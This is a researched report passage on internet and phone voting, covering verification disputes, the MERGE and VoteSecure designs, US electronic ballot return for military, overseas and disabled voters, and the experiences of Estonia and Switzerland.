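Suppose officials receive five complaints. Some voters press the wrong name and blame the machine, and others might lie to void an election they lost. A complaining voter can show officials her second device, but she controls what it displays. If officials ignore the complaints, 95 changed votes stand. If they rerun the election whenever a few people complain, any small group can cancel an election it expects to lose.

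This was a practical problem in New South Wales, Australia, which let people vote online in its 2015 state election and check their votes afterwards. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), the checks gave officials no evidence for or against a complaint, so complaints caused by an attack would have been hard to tell apart from the usual ones from voters who had made mistakes.

The signers overstated slightly when they wrote that nobody knows of a protocol for settling such disputes that could possibly work. Cryptographers have proved that some voting protocols can settle them, but the proofs depend on assumptions about how voters, devices and officials communicate. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold when people vote on their own phones.

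Critics usually estimate how many internet voters would check their votes from the Michigan experiment with misprinted ballots, where the rate was about 7 percent. In Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025), Andrew Appel asked how many would carry out a harder check on two devices if so few looked properly at a sheet of paper. His guess that the rate would be lower is reasonable, but the experiment did not test internet voters, and its checking rate rose sharply with the right prompting.

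The signers also went too far in saying that verification adds no useful security. If an attacker changed 10,000 votes and 1 percent of voters checked theirs, officials would receive about 100 complaints. Officials could not tell which votes were wrong or correct the result, but they would have good reason to investigate. Nobody would notice the same attack on ballots sent by email. Verifiable voting therefore answers part of the old objection, because a large attack would probably no longer go unnoticed.

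### MERGE

In 2024 a team with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to combine internet return with paper ballots, which can settle disputes. VotingWorks, which develops voting machines, led the project. Several members of the team had long experience with the security arguments. The Australian cryptographer Vanessa Teague led the design of the protocol, MERGE, and Dan Wallach, who had helped expose Diebold's flaws in 2003, managed the programme at DARPA.

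A soldier would put her military identity card into a kiosk on her base and vote on its touchscreen. The kiosk would print a ballot and an addressed envelope for her to mail, and the ballot would take about five days to arrive. The kiosk would also send an encrypted copy over the internet, and her home election office would count that copy immediately.

The paper ballots would be used later, in a risk-limiting audit. If a paper ballot never arrived, the auditors would treat it as a vote for every losing candidate. That makes the audit harder to pass, so it would probably lead to a full hand count if missing or mismatched ballots could have changed the winner.

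Appel and Stark (2024), in *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways*, agreed that some of these ideas were sound in theory. Their main objection was that the system depends on a binding audit of every contest, without which officials would be counting votes from the internet. Only about 5 percent of American voters lived in states with binding risk-limiting audits (Colorado, Rhode Island and Virginia), and even those states audited only some contests. None of the states that accept ballots electronically had a rule for auditing with paper that arrived after election day.

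They also found ways a hacked kiosk could undermine the paper safeguard. It could print the wrong choices and rely on most soldiers not to read them. Or it could print a wrong address on the envelopes of people who voted for the candidate the attacker disliked, so their ballots would get lost.

The designers had conceded part of this, writing that officials "might be tempted (or legally required)" to count the electronic votes without the full audit. Much of the dispute was therefore about how people promoted the research. In its FAQ, DARPA denied that the system was internet voting, but left each election office to decide whether the paper or the digital ballot was official. VotingWorks' president, Ben Adida, told *Stars and Stripes* that he was exploring a pilot in the first half of 2025.

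Appel and Stark have the stronger argument, since the electronic votes decide the result unless the audit leads to a full count. But MERGE comes closer to meeting the old objection than anything else in this section. If a state audited every contest and had soldiers mark their ballots by hand, a hacker would find it much harder to change the winner unnoticed. Even then, an earlier count might not be worth the trouble, because many states already accept military ballots that arrive after election day.

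Appel and Stark suggested keeping the kiosk but dropping the internet return. The kiosk could find the right ballot, print it for the soldier to mark with a pen, address the envelope and track it through the mail.

### VoteSecure

Bradley Tusk had meanwhile paid for a verifiable voting system of his own. In 2024 his foundation asked Free & Fair to develop its cryptography, according to the company's *RDE for Secure Voting Systems*. Free & Fair worked on it for 16 months with two specialist partners and released VoteSecure as open-source software in November 2025.

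Sheila Nix, the chief executive of Tusk's Mobile Voting Project and a former chief of staff to Vice President Kamala Harris, argued in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack* (August 2026) that phone voting would raise turnout, reduce extremism and help people such as nurses working double shifts and families displaced by wildfires.

She also had an argument that earlier supporters of internet voting did not, because mail voting was now under threat. Critics have always told people who cannot get to the polls to vote by mail, but President Trump had issued orders to restrict it. A judge blocked one that would have had the Postal Service decide who could receive a ballot. In June, the Supreme Court voted only five to four to uphold state laws that count ballots postmarked by election day but delivered later. If the mail became unreliable or the law changed, the critics' usual alternative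 would be much weaker. That would increase the need for another method without making phones any safer.

Nix's evidence that phone voting works is thinner. She reported that turnout had "skyrocketed" in a water district election in Seattle and that all voters in Denver had preferred voting by phone, but voters can like an app without knowing whether it recorded their votes correctly. Voatz supplied the Denver app and also ran pilots in West Virginia and Utah, two more places on Nix's list.

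The developers describe VoteSecure more modestly than their sponsor does. Kiniry and Zimmerman compare it to a car's engine, because a vendor still has to add the voting app, the servers, the identity checks and a procedure for handling failed checks. Tusk called it "the most secure voting technology we've ever had", as quoted by Free Speech For People (2026), a group that campaigns against internet voting. The group says he presented it as a finished app. *The New York Times* reported that Anchorage, Alaska, would soon use it, and the city clerk publicly denied this. According to Free Speech For People's *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026), Tusk repeated the claim until the city sent him a cease-and-desist letter.

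Unlike the cast-or-check method, VoteSecure lets a voter use a second device to check her encrypted ballot and then cast that same ballot. This is much easier to understand than checking one ballot and casting another. But the second device is probably her own computer, and software on it could extract the random numbers that prove how she voted. The signers of the 2026 letter warned that vote buyers could collect such proofs automatically from many people.

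The developers replied, "We make no claim of receipt-freeness." They questioned how much secrecy was possible when nobody supervises the voter. That doubt is reasonable, since someone voting by mail can film herself filling in the ballot. The signers are again concerned about scale, because a program can check thousands of mathematical proofs without anyone watching a video.

The developers called the criticism about malicious software "correct—and universal", since no known technique fully protects an unsupervised device. They also agreed that a complete voting system must be able to settle disputes and that VoteSecure did not fully specify how, but they left this to the companies that would build on it. The signers considered this a serious gap, because a vendor cannot supply a procedure that researchers have not yet invented.

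On January 13, 2026, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira reported a flaw that the developers had not anticipated. It allowed a "clash attack". *vVote* (2014), which describes an earlier verifiable system, explains this kind of attack in general terms. Suppose Ann and Bob both vote for Smith. Hostile software gives Bob a copy of Ann's encrypted ballot and the same tracking code. Both find the code on the public list and are satisfied, but the list contains only one vote for Smith instead of two. The attacker can then cast Bob's unused ballot for Jones.

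Kiniry and Zimmerman say they have used a small protocol change and some extra checks to correct three problems that outside researchers found in the first releases, presumably including this one. Publishing the code worked as it should, and much better than Voatz's secrecy had, because the researchers found the problems when no public election had used the software. The signers could still point out that an experienced team had missed a type of attack cryptographers had known about for more than a decade.

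The two sides therefore agree on nearly all the technical facts but compare VoteSecure with different alternatives. Kiniry and Zimmerman note that some Americans already return ballots by email or fax, and that companies will probably build more online systems. They would rather those companies use cryptography that everyone can inspect. The signers compare VoteSecure with paper ballots and worry that officials will take its release as a sign that internet voting is now safe.

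VoteSecure would be an improvement over email if a good vendor built it into a working system and enough voters did the checks. This doesn't support Tusk's larger goal, though, because most of the people he wants to reach currently vote on paper, and phone voting would expose them to a new risk.

Nix's remaining safeguard, printing each phone ballot at the election office, has the same weakness as the printouts in the Pentagon's 2000 pilot. As Free Speech For People pointed out, an attacker can change the vote before it reaches the printer.

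### The campaign in the states

The Mobile Voting Project has focused on municipal elections, which Nix says have low turnout and give it a chance to build trust by starting small. In Maryland, House Bill 1066 proposed letting certain voters return ballots over the internet in city and town elections.

Verified Voting (2026) opposed the bill in a February letter to a House committee. By then, critics had more material to draw on than the SERVE critics, who had to write their own report and hope a newspaper would cover it. The committee's file includes the four federal agencies' assessment, which rated delivering blank ballots as low risk and returning marked ones as high risk, and the letter from the 21 computer scientists, then five weeks old. Verified Voting also quoted the Senate Intelligence Committee's advice that states resist online voting.

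Gowri Ramachandran of the Brennan Center added an argument about timing. She wrote that Russia, China and Iran had targeted American election systems in every federal election since 2016, while federal agencies had cut back their security help to local offices. She also worried that untested technology would help people who wanted to undermine confidence in elections.

Starting with small elections makes some sense, because a foreign government has little interest in who sits on a town council. But local races can turn on a few dozen votes, so an attacker would need to change very few, and a candidate's supporter might be motivated to try. A trial with no detected attacks would also be weak evidence of security, as the SERVE critics had argued, and the campaign plans to expand from these elections to larger ones.

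In an August account of the campaign's progress, Nix mentioned earlier pilots and local elections, including some in Alaskan cities that April, but no new state law.

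## Military, overseas and disabled voters, and the states that accept ballots online

Some Americans were voting online long before anyone campaigned for phone voting. Thirty-three states and territories let military voters away from home return a marked ballot by email, fax or web portal, according to *State of the Military Voter* by the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP), the Pentagon office that ran the 84-voter trial in 2000. Most of them let civilians abroad do the same. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia also allow it for voters with disabilities, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026).

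The critics have had the least success here, because they were asking states to take away an existing way to vote from people with good reasons to want it.

### How the exceptions spread

Verified Voting's *Internet Voting* lists 35 states and territories that accept some ballots electronically, with the year each began. The list includes Idaho, where only voters in an emergency qualify.

| First year | Number | States and territories |
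|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 12 | Alaska, District of Columbia, Hawaii, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Maine, New Jersey, North Dakota, South Carolina, Texas, U.S. Virgin Islands |
| 2000–2004 | 11 | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| 2005–2009 | 4 | Idaho, Iowa, Utah, West Virginia |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | Delaware, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon, Washington |
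| 2015–2026 | 2 | Alabama, Michigan |

Twenty-three of the 35 had started by 2004, the year the Pentagon cancelled SERVE, and 12 of those had started before the 2000 workshop met. The earliest began with fax, which few people then thought of as internet voting. Five states started in 2010, the year after Congress ordered every state to offer blank ballots electronically. Some of them may have concluded that if they could email ballots to voters, voters could email them back.

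Since 2012, only Alabama and Michigan have joined the states that accept ballots online, and Michigan did so in 2026 for military voters only. Researchers' warnings may have helped slow the spread, although most interested states had already acted by then. A law also does not always lead to a working system. In 2013 Connecticut's legislature told officials to choose a way for military and overseas voters to return ballots so that they arrived before the polls closed. In *Electronic Ballot Return for UOCAVA Voters* (2013), NCSL expected the state to permit electronic return from September 2014, but Verified Voting lists no internet voting there today.

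Since 2018, when the National Academies advised against internet voting, nine states that already accepted ballots electronically have added another method of electronic return, as have some counties in Arizona and Oregon. West Virginia's online voting program grew from 24 counties in 2018 to the whole state in 2020, and is now also open to voters with physical disabilities and first responders on duty outside their county.

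States differ widely in who may return a ballot electronically. Texas limits it to troops and their families in combat or danger zones, and to astronauts. Nevada includes tribal members who live on a reservation. Alaska allows it for any voter who applies within 15 days of the election.

When floods washed out roads in San Juan County, Utah, in November 2026, the lieutenant governor authorised people cut off from the polls to vote through a portal meant for overseas and disabled voters. *Is the future of voting electronic?* (Hausmann, 2026), published by the news site Democracy Docket, reported that 244 did. This is hard to object to as a response to a flood, but the organisers of the 2000 workshop assumed that few people would use the exception they made for special groups, and a state with a working portal can add each new group at almost no cost. The lieutenant governor's office said it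 knew of no security problems. The same is true of nearly every such election and, for the reasons the SERVE critics gave, is little evidence that the voting was secure.

### The case for voters abroad

About 2.2 million American citizens of voting age lived abroad in 2024, and only 11 percent of them voted, compared with 76 percent at home. To separate the effect of obstacles from lack of interest, FVAP's *Overseas Citizen Population Analysis* compared turnout in countries where voting by mail is easy with turnout where it is hard. It estimated that 31.6 percent would have voted without the obstacles of living abroad, which would have added roughly 460,000 votes. The estimate depends on a model, and people who gave up on voting years ago because of bad mail service may be counted as uninterested.

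Unreliable mail is certainly part of the problem. Three quarters of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who had requested ballots had less reliable local mail than in the United States, as did more than half of those in South and Central America and the Caribbean. States cannot fix another country's postal service, and these voters may end up not voting if they are advised to use the mail.

FVAP also has the best evidence that electronic return helps. After the 2024 election, it invited 45,000 people who had requested ballots from abroad to take an online survey, and 5,814 did. The researchers asked respondents how they had returned their ballots, then compared the answers with records of whether they had voted.

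| Obstacles to voting in the voter's country | Vote recorded, electronic return | Vote recorded, return by mail |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 92% | 80% |
| Lowest quarter | 94% | 83% |
| Second lowest | 85% | 64% |
| Second highest | 75% | 68% |
| Highest quarter | 80% | 83% |

The worldwide difference of 12 points is statistically significant and large. If it were entirely due to electronic return, about one in eight mailed ballots would have gone uncounted because they were not sent electronically.

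Slow mail may not explain the advantage. Voters chose how to return their ballots, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how organised they are. Only 13 percent of the people invited took part, and they had to do so online. If slow mail were the cause, the advantage should also be biggest in the countries with the worst obstacles. It disappears there, although only 79 people in that group had returned ballots by mail.

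But a real benefit could still produce that pattern. In a country with terrible mail, the people who still use it may be those near a reliable post office or an embassy, while everyone else switches to email. FVAP suggests another explanation, that people who return ballots electronically from such places send them very late. Electronic return probably saves some votes, but the survey can't show how many.

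The table also can't measure security. The election office records a vote when it receives a ballot and credits the voter with it. If a malicious program on a voter's laptop had changed her choice from Smith to Jones before the ballot arrived, she would still appear in the table as a success.

Other figures suggest that the number of ballots lost on the return journey is modest. In 2024, election offices counted about 905,000 regular ballots from military and overseas voters and rejected about 30,000, according to FVAP's *Report to Congress 2024*. Around half of the rejected ballots, roughly 15,000, had missed the deadline. That is between one and two percent of all those returned. These figures exclude ballots lost in the mail and voters who did not return a ballot because they saw it would be too late.

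Between September and November 2024, ballots from overseas military voters took an average of 5.8 days to reach election offices, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP). Some deliveries may have been much slower, but the average makes the soldier in a distant posting, who features in most speeches for internet voting, a weaker example than the civilian in a country with failing mail. Civilians abroad are also the larger group. They received 70 percent of the 1.3 million ballots that election offices sent to military and overseas voters in 2024, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025).

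### How many ballots came back online

The commission found that postal mail was still the most common way for both groups to return ballots in 2024. FVAP has more detailed records from eight states and four local jurisdictions, which together cover about a third of these voters. Where those states and jurisdictions accept electronic return, mail was only slightly ahead.

FVAP's survey of civilians abroad allows a rough estimate of how many ballots are returned electronically. About 69 percent of respondents came from states that allow electronic return, and 62 percent of the respondents there who returned a ballot used it, which makes about four in ten overall. Applying that share to the roughly 247,000 votes that FVAP attributes to people with foreign addresses gives about 100,000 ballots, before adding the military. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because an online survey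 probably exaggerates the share who vote online, while the commission counts many more overseas voters than FVAP does.

The Pentagon wanted 100,000 volunteers for SERVE, its internet voting project, but critics persuaded a deputy secretary to stop it. A comparable number of people now vote online through dozens of separate arrangements, and no single official could cancel them all.

Some states that accept ballots online could not say how many they receive. Colorado, Massachusetts and Rhode Island all accept votes electronically, but the records they gave FVAP did not show how any ballot had been returned. An election office that permits internet voting ought to know how many ballots arrive that way, because otherwise it cannot tell whether they could have decided a close race.

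### Electronic out, paper back

Since the SERVE report, the researchers have consistently recommended sending overseas voters a blank ballot electronically and having them return the marked one on paper. This removes one of the two trips through the mail. It also keeps the vote off the internet, so an attacker who interferes with a blank ballot can at worst delay it or send the wrong one, which the voter has a chance of noticing.

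Congress based the MOVE Act of 2009 on that division. Besides the 45-day deadline and the electronic delivery of blank ballots, it requires states to send ballots automatically for the rest of the calendar year to voters with a standing request.

The act seems to have worked fairly well. In 2024, 15 percent of military voters in FVAP's survey reported that their ballot had come late or not at all, half the rate before the act, though other things also changed over those 15 years. Sending blank ballots electronically appears to help most in the countries with the highest obstacles, where people who received their ballot that way were over 43 percent more likely to vote successfully than people who got it by mail. Voters also chose how to receive their ballots, so this comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the one for electronic return. Still, it supports the compromise in the same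 places where the survey found no advantage for returning ballots online.

Blind voters won a similar arrangement through lawsuits. During the pandemic, voters who could not read a paper ballot sued several states that offered them few other ways to vote from home. In 2020, Virginia and New Hampshire agreed to provide absentee ballots that voters could mark on their own computers with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. New York agreed to do so statewide in a 2022 settlement. In all three states, voters still had to print the ballot and return it on paper, a system specialists call "remote accessible vote-by-mail".

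In North Carolina, a federal judge ordered the state to let blind voters use its portal for military and overseas voters, so they could also return their ballots electronically. In New Jersey, opponents of internet voting went to court after the state tried a portal for disabled voters to return ballots online in a few local elections in May 2020. The state did not use the portal in the July primary.

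Americans abroad also sued that year. In *Harley v. Kosinski*, they asked a federal court in Brooklyn to make several states accept ballots by email or fax because the pandemic had disrupted international mail. The judge declined to order this before the election. Courts are generally reluctant to change voting procedures close to an election, so the decision shows little about how such a claim would fare with more time.

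### Voters who cannot handle paper

Printing and mailing a ballot is a nuisance for a soldier, but a voter who cannot see the page or hold an envelope may have to give up the secret ballot to do it.

California lets voters with print disabilities (conditions that stop a person from reading, marking or handling a paper ballot) mark their ballots on their own devices. According to the *Plaintiffs' Second Amended Complaint* (2025) in a federal lawsuit, they must then print their selections, put the printout in an envelope, sign and seal it, and arrange for its return. Many need help with at least one of those steps, and the helper, perhaps a roommate or a print shop clerk, can then see how they voted. Mark Riccobono of the National Federation of the Blind told Marketplace that even a blind voter who manages alone may sign in the wrong place and lose her vote, and that some blind people have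 no reason to own a printer.

On October 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim ruled in *California Council of the Blind v. Weber* that California's vote-by-mail program discriminates against disabled voters under federal and state law. *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters* (Maccarone, 2026), an announcement by one of the groups that brought the case, describes her reasoning. California had argued that voters may choose who helps them. Kim answered that being allowed to have help is different from being required to have it, and that requiring it "is antithetical to voting in secret".

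Everett Mitchell, a state judge in Wisconsin, had reached a similar conclusion that August. Disabled voters there are worse off than in California, because Wisconsin emails absentee ballots to military and overseas voters but makes disabled voters fill theirs in on paper.

Neither judge immediately ordered electronic return. Kim left the remedy for later, and a hearing was due on October 19, too late to affect the midterms, according to Hausmann (2026), in *In win for voters with disabilities, court strikes down California mail ballot*. Earlier in the case, she had refused to let blind voters return ballots by fax, as the plaintiffs said military voters could, because she thought the secretary of state had no authority to provide that option, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In Wisconsin, Mitchell sent the question to trial because the two sides disagreed about how difficult and risky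 an electronic system would be, Bauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Wisconsin judge rules that paper absentee ballots violate rights of certain disabled*. An appeals court had already overturned his 2024 order for electronic ballots, saying the order would have disrupted the status quo.

The judges agree with disabled voters that the paper compromise fails them, but have not yet decided whether internet voting is the remedy. The expert warnings will probably matter most in that decision. A state normally has to make only the reasonable changes that disabled people ask for, and the risk to other voters affects whether a change is reasonable.

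The compromise also has the weakness that Rivest and Wack conceded in 2006, because a blind voter who prints her ballot at home cannot check it unaided. If software on her computer changed her choice before printing, she would mail the wrong vote without knowing it. Hausmann reported that two of the California plaintiffs had to hire assistants to help check parts of their ballots.

Paper return still protects everyone else from large-scale attacks, but the voter it burdens most gets the least from it.

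Barbara Simons, one of the four SERVE critics, told Hausmann in November that she wants disabled people to have full access to voting, but that the secret ballot prevents voters from confirming with the election office that it recorded their online vote correctly. Alexia Kemerling of the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) replied that security and accessibility do not have to be mutually exclusive, and that an election that shuts people out is not secure either.

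Kemerling stretches the word "secure", but her underlying point is sound. Under the present rules, some blind voters are certain to lose their privacy at every election, whereas an attack on a return portal is only possible. The critics can answer that a roommate learns one person's vote, while a hacked portal could change thousands. Expertise in computer security cannot settle whether a small risk to the result justifies a certain loss of privacy for a few people.

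The advocates say they want electronic return only for small groups who need it, but in Wisconsin neither the plaintiffs nor the elections commission had any estimate of how many voters would ask for it. Under Mitchell's 2024 order, anyone who certified that they could not read or mark a paper ballot without help would have qualified. The rule is humane, since nobody should need a doctor's letter to vote, but it gives officials no firm limit on how many people could return ballots electronically, and so no firm limit on the risk.

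Critics often point disabled voters to the accessible machines in polling places, and the figures give this some support. Among voters who need help with daily activities, 9 percent needed assistance to vote in person and 22 percent to vote by mail, according to AAPD's *Making Voting Accessible to Voters with Print Disabilities* (2023). But people who can get to a polling place may differ from those who stay at home, and the machines don't help people who cannot travel.

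A state could instead send election workers to such a voter's home with an accessible machine and a printer. The voter would mark the ballot alone, and the machine would feed the printout into an envelope. This would cost money and still involve other people, but they would not need to see the vote. It would at least be worth estimating the cost before a court concludes that a web portal is the only remedy.

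### Email or a portal

The rulings also raise the question of whether states that already accept ballots electronically protect blind voters' privacy. An emailed ballot arrives with the voter's name attached, so the clerk who opens it can see how that person voted. If blind voters have the right to vote "privately and independently", email meets the second requirement but not the first. Only a system built to separate voters' names from their votes could meet both.

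Researchers who oppose online voting portals have been accused of leaving voters with worse options, such as email return. Portals are easier to challenge because, unlike email return, a portal has a vendor, a name and software that can be examined. Researchers can publish its flaws, and a state can drop the portal. Washington, D.C. dropped its portal's upload function after the 2010 test but kept email and fax return.

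For any single ballot, the charge is mostly right. A well-made portal can encrypt the vote from the voter's device to the election office, check who is sending it and confirm that it arrived. Ordinary email may pass through several companies' servers, and it requires clerks to open attachments from strangers, which is how many break-ins begin. Neither offers much protection against malware on the voter's own computer.

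The critics have two fair replies. Email is so clumsy that few people would propose it for a whole electorate, while a portal that is easy to use encourages expansion, as in West Virginia and Utah. A flaw in one vendor's portal could also affect every state that uses it, whereas emailed ballots go to thousands of separate county inboxes. That separation offers some protection, but it also means that many small offices each have to defend themselves.

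Verified Voting counts email and fax as internet voting and opposes them along with portals, and federal agencies rated electronic ballot return in general as high-risk. But blocking a portal is much easier than ending email return, so a campaign against all of these methods can leave the least secure one in use.

Email is also cheap. Nearly half the election jurisdictions in the commission's 2024 survey had ten or fewer registered military and overseas voters. Clerks with so few of these voters will not pay to have a secure website built, and many would rather not buy one from a vendor.

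Of the five states with the most military and overseas voters, California and Florida accept marked ballots by fax or mail but not by email. FVAP used to accept ballots by email and forward them by fax, which gave one more office a copy of the voter's ballot. It ended that service in August 2025, according to Voting Rights Lab's *150 Years of Military and Overseas Voting Now Under Threat* (2025). The advocacy group called the service critical for voters without reliable mail or another electronic option. Few soldiers own a fax machine, so most can now hardly use the fax option in states that accept faxes but not email.

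The politics of electronic ballot return no longer follow the lines of the older disputes. In June 2026 the Voting Rights Lab (2026) recommended that states offer it to military and overseas voters, alongside more drop boxes and better tracking of mailed ballots. On the right, the America First Policy Institute's *An Analysis of the Federal Voting Assistance Program and Recommendations for Improvement* (2026) accused the program of promoting "insecure ballot methods". Computer scientists may not welcome all of their new allies, having spent years explaining that a flaw is not evidence of fraud.

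Since 1996, New Jersey has let military and overseas voters send a ballot by fax, and later by email, but they must also mail the paper copy. The electronic copy can arrive before the deadline, and officials can check it against the paper afterwards. This resembles MERGE but uses simpler technology, and like MERGE it depends on officials making that check before the result is final. It is probably the best arrangement now in use for a civilian in a country with slow mail, but a blind voter would still have to handle a printed ballot.

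## Estonia, Switzerland and other countries that tried it

Most of the American states that accept ballots online limit the option to voters who are abroad, in the military or disabled. Estonia has offered it to every voter since 2005. In the 2023 parliamentary election, 312,181 people voted online, 51.2 percent of all voters, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). Switzerland has run trials on and off for about as long.

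Some of the researchers who opposed internet voting in the United States also examined these systems and raised much the same objections. If the evidence alone had settled the American dispute, it would probably have settled the Estonian and Swiss ones the same way.

### Estonia's identity cards and repeat voting

Estonia issues every citizen a card whose chip holds cryptographic keys. People use the card for banking and public services as well as voting. To vote online, a citizen downloads a program, identifies herself with the card and a PIN, picks a candidate and signs the encrypted ballot with a second PIN. Officials remove the signature before they decrypt the ballot, much as American clerks separate an absentee ballot from its envelope.

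Estonia's ID card lets voters prove their identity online, a problem that American projects handled clumsily. SERVE needed "trusted agents" to check civilians' papers in person, and Washington, D.C. mailed PINs that its own server then exposed. But when a whole country relies on one card, one flaw can affect voters across the country. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in the chip that could have let someone impersonate a cardholder. The government learned of it before that October's local elections, let people vote online anyway, and suspended the affected cards' certificates a few weeks later. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, and Zeynep Tufekci, a critic of online voting, credited officials with acting quickly in Scientific American's *Online Voting Seems like a Great Idea*.

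An Estonian who has voted online can vote again, and only her last online vote counts. A paper vote cancels all her online votes. This protects people who vote where someone can watch them, because neither a husband standing over his wife nor a vote buyer can be sure that the vote won't be changed later. Estonia's president challenged the rule in 2005, partly because only online voters could change their votes. The Supreme Court upheld it that September, and an official reply on Rahvaalgatus, a site for citizens' petitions, still cites the ruling as proof that online voting is constitutional.

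Repeat voting gives voters a protection against coercion that American absentee voters lack, but it doesn't stop a hostile program on the voter's computer and may even help it.

### The 2014 analysis and the government's reply

J. Alex Halderman and Harri Hursti, who had both taken apart Diebold's machines, were among the foreign observers at Estonia's local elections in October 2013. Their team then rebuilt the voting system in a laboratory, using server code that Estonia had published, and attacked both the voter's computer and the servers. On the voter's computer, a malicious program recorded her PINs while she voted and checked her vote as usual. The next time she put her ID card in the reader, perhaps for online banking, the program cast a different vote. On the servers, malicious code introduced while officials were setting up the system could reach the offline computer that counted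 the votes.

The observers had also watched officials at work, partly through videos the officials had posted. Staff downloaded software over unprotected connections, typed passwords in view of a camera and moved results on a personal USB stick. These lapses were the strongest evidence because they happened during a real election. The team published its findings in May 2014, shortly before the European Parliament elections, and urged Estonia to stop voting online.

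The electoral committee replied that the system had withstood years of reviews and tests, that the attacks would be very hard to carry out in practice, and that online voting was safer than paper. It also complained that the researchers had gone to the press just before an election. That complaint was fair, since officials had little time to respond, but the safety claim was much weaker, because an attack of the kind the team demonstrated would not have shown up in the record of past elections.

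The findings were easier to dismiss because the Centre Party, which governed the capital, had long opposed online voting, so both its supporters and its opponents could read the report in partisan terms. According to the reply on Rahvaalgatus, an expert from ODIHR, the European election-monitoring office, told an Estonian committee that distrust of online voting was often tied to disputes between parties, and also praised the independent auditors and the reliability of the count.

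Estonia kept online voting but changed parts of it. Since 2017 the servers have shuffled the encrypted ballots and produced mathematical proofs that auditors can check, which makes it much harder for an insider to alter the count. The proofs cover only the ballots the servers receive, so they can't reveal that a voter's computer sent the wrong one. Voters can use a phone to check that the ballot box holds the vote they meant to cast, up to three times within 15 minutes of voting. Since 2021 they have also been able to replace an online vote with a paper one on election day. A 2016 Oxford University review praised many of the system's procedures but noted how much officials relied on knowing and trusting one another. Tufekci thought other countries would find that hard to copy.

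### Estonia's court and the phone

Observers have since won several cases in Estonia's Supreme Court (Riigikohus). Märt Põder, an election observer, complained that the election service had published the source code on October 3, 2025, three days after the public trial vote. The service replied that the law only required publication before voting began on October 13, and that releasing unfinished versions could confuse people. The court ruled that observers need the code before the trial to do their job, but saw no reason to think that the delay had affected the trial's result or made the online vote unlawful (Riigikohus, 2025). According to the court's summary, other complaints it upheld that year concerned the electoral committee's conduct, such as holding a meeting by email that observers could not follow.

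The same committee has changed its mind about phones. In 2025 a voter sued it for not creating a mobile voting app. The committee told the court that nobody could independently check an app downloaded from Google's or Apple's store. The court dismissed the complaint because the committee had wide discretion and voters had no right to demand phone voting (summary published by Riigikohus).

On October 29, 2026, the committee approved phone voting for the 2027 parliamentary election. Its chair, Ingrid Kullerkann, said most members considered the risks low enough, and the election service cited a successful public trial. Põder and the organisation Ausad Valimised ("Fair Elections") appealed, and on November 27 the court overturned the decision.

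Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026) summarises the court's reasons. App stores would distribute the app on their standard terms, outside Estonian law, and the court could not rule out that a store might change how the app worked. The committee had also not shown that a small possible rise in turnout was worth the risk. The court added that the arrangement could damage confidence even if nothing went wrong.

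The ruling allowed voting by computer to continue, although a home computer can also run hostile software. The court objected to a private company standing between the state and the voter, a narrower concern than the one American critics raise. Still, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted the new system, as the SERVE critics had asked.

### Switzerland's published code

Convenient voting matters more in Switzerland than in most countries because its citizens vote so often. In 2018 they voted on ten national questions. Most people vote by post. Several cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, already let some people vote online when the government considered a large expansion.

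Switzerland's current system uses paper to check the computer. Each voter receives a sheet in the post with a different code beside each possible answer. She votes on a website, which then shows her the codes for the answers it received. If she voted yes and sees the code printed beside no, she can stop and vote by post or in person, because her vote isn't final until she enters another code from the sheet. She doesn't have to prove anything to an official, so the Swiss design avoids much of the problem of disputed checks in American proposals. It still depends on voters comparing the codes and on the printers keeping them secret.

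In early 2019 Swiss Post, which ran one of the systems, made its source code available and offered about $150,000 in rewards for breaking into it. Three independent teams soon found that someone could alter votes undetected. The flaw was in the proof meant to show that the servers had shuffled the encrypted ballots without changing any votes. Whoever chose certain numbers used in the proof could secretly pick them so that a false proof passed.

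Swiss Post correctly replied that an attacker would need control of its servers and help from insiders, but the proof was meant to protect the vote from exactly those people. Swiss Post also admitted that the mistake had been known since 2017 and that its Spanish supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it. The teams found it by reading the code, and a test limited to attacks on the website would probably have missed it. One team worked from a leaked copy of the code because it did not accept the conditions for official access.

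Vanessa Teague, Olivier Pereira and Sarah Jamie Lewis then found another flaw, this time in the version that four cantons already used. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the May 2019 vote, and in June the government dropped its plan to make online voting a permanent option.

New South Wales used software from the same company and was in the middle of a state election that March. Its electoral commission acknowledged that the shuffling flaw affected its system but went ahead with online voting, saying that the affected computer was not connected to any network.

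### Expert reviews and a limited restart

The Swiss government asked academics what a new trial would need, then paid independent experts to examine Swiss Post's rebuilt system and published their reports. The experts included Teague, Pereira and Thomas Haines, who had been among the first to find the shuffling flaw. Cantons could resume online voting in 2023, when the Federal Chancellery announced licences for Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau. It later announced one for Graubünden, which allowed only a limited section of the electorate to vote online.

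The testing continues every year. In 2026 outsiders earned 38,000 francs for reporting six flaws in Swiss Post's e-voting system, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). One flaw was high-risk and none was critical, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

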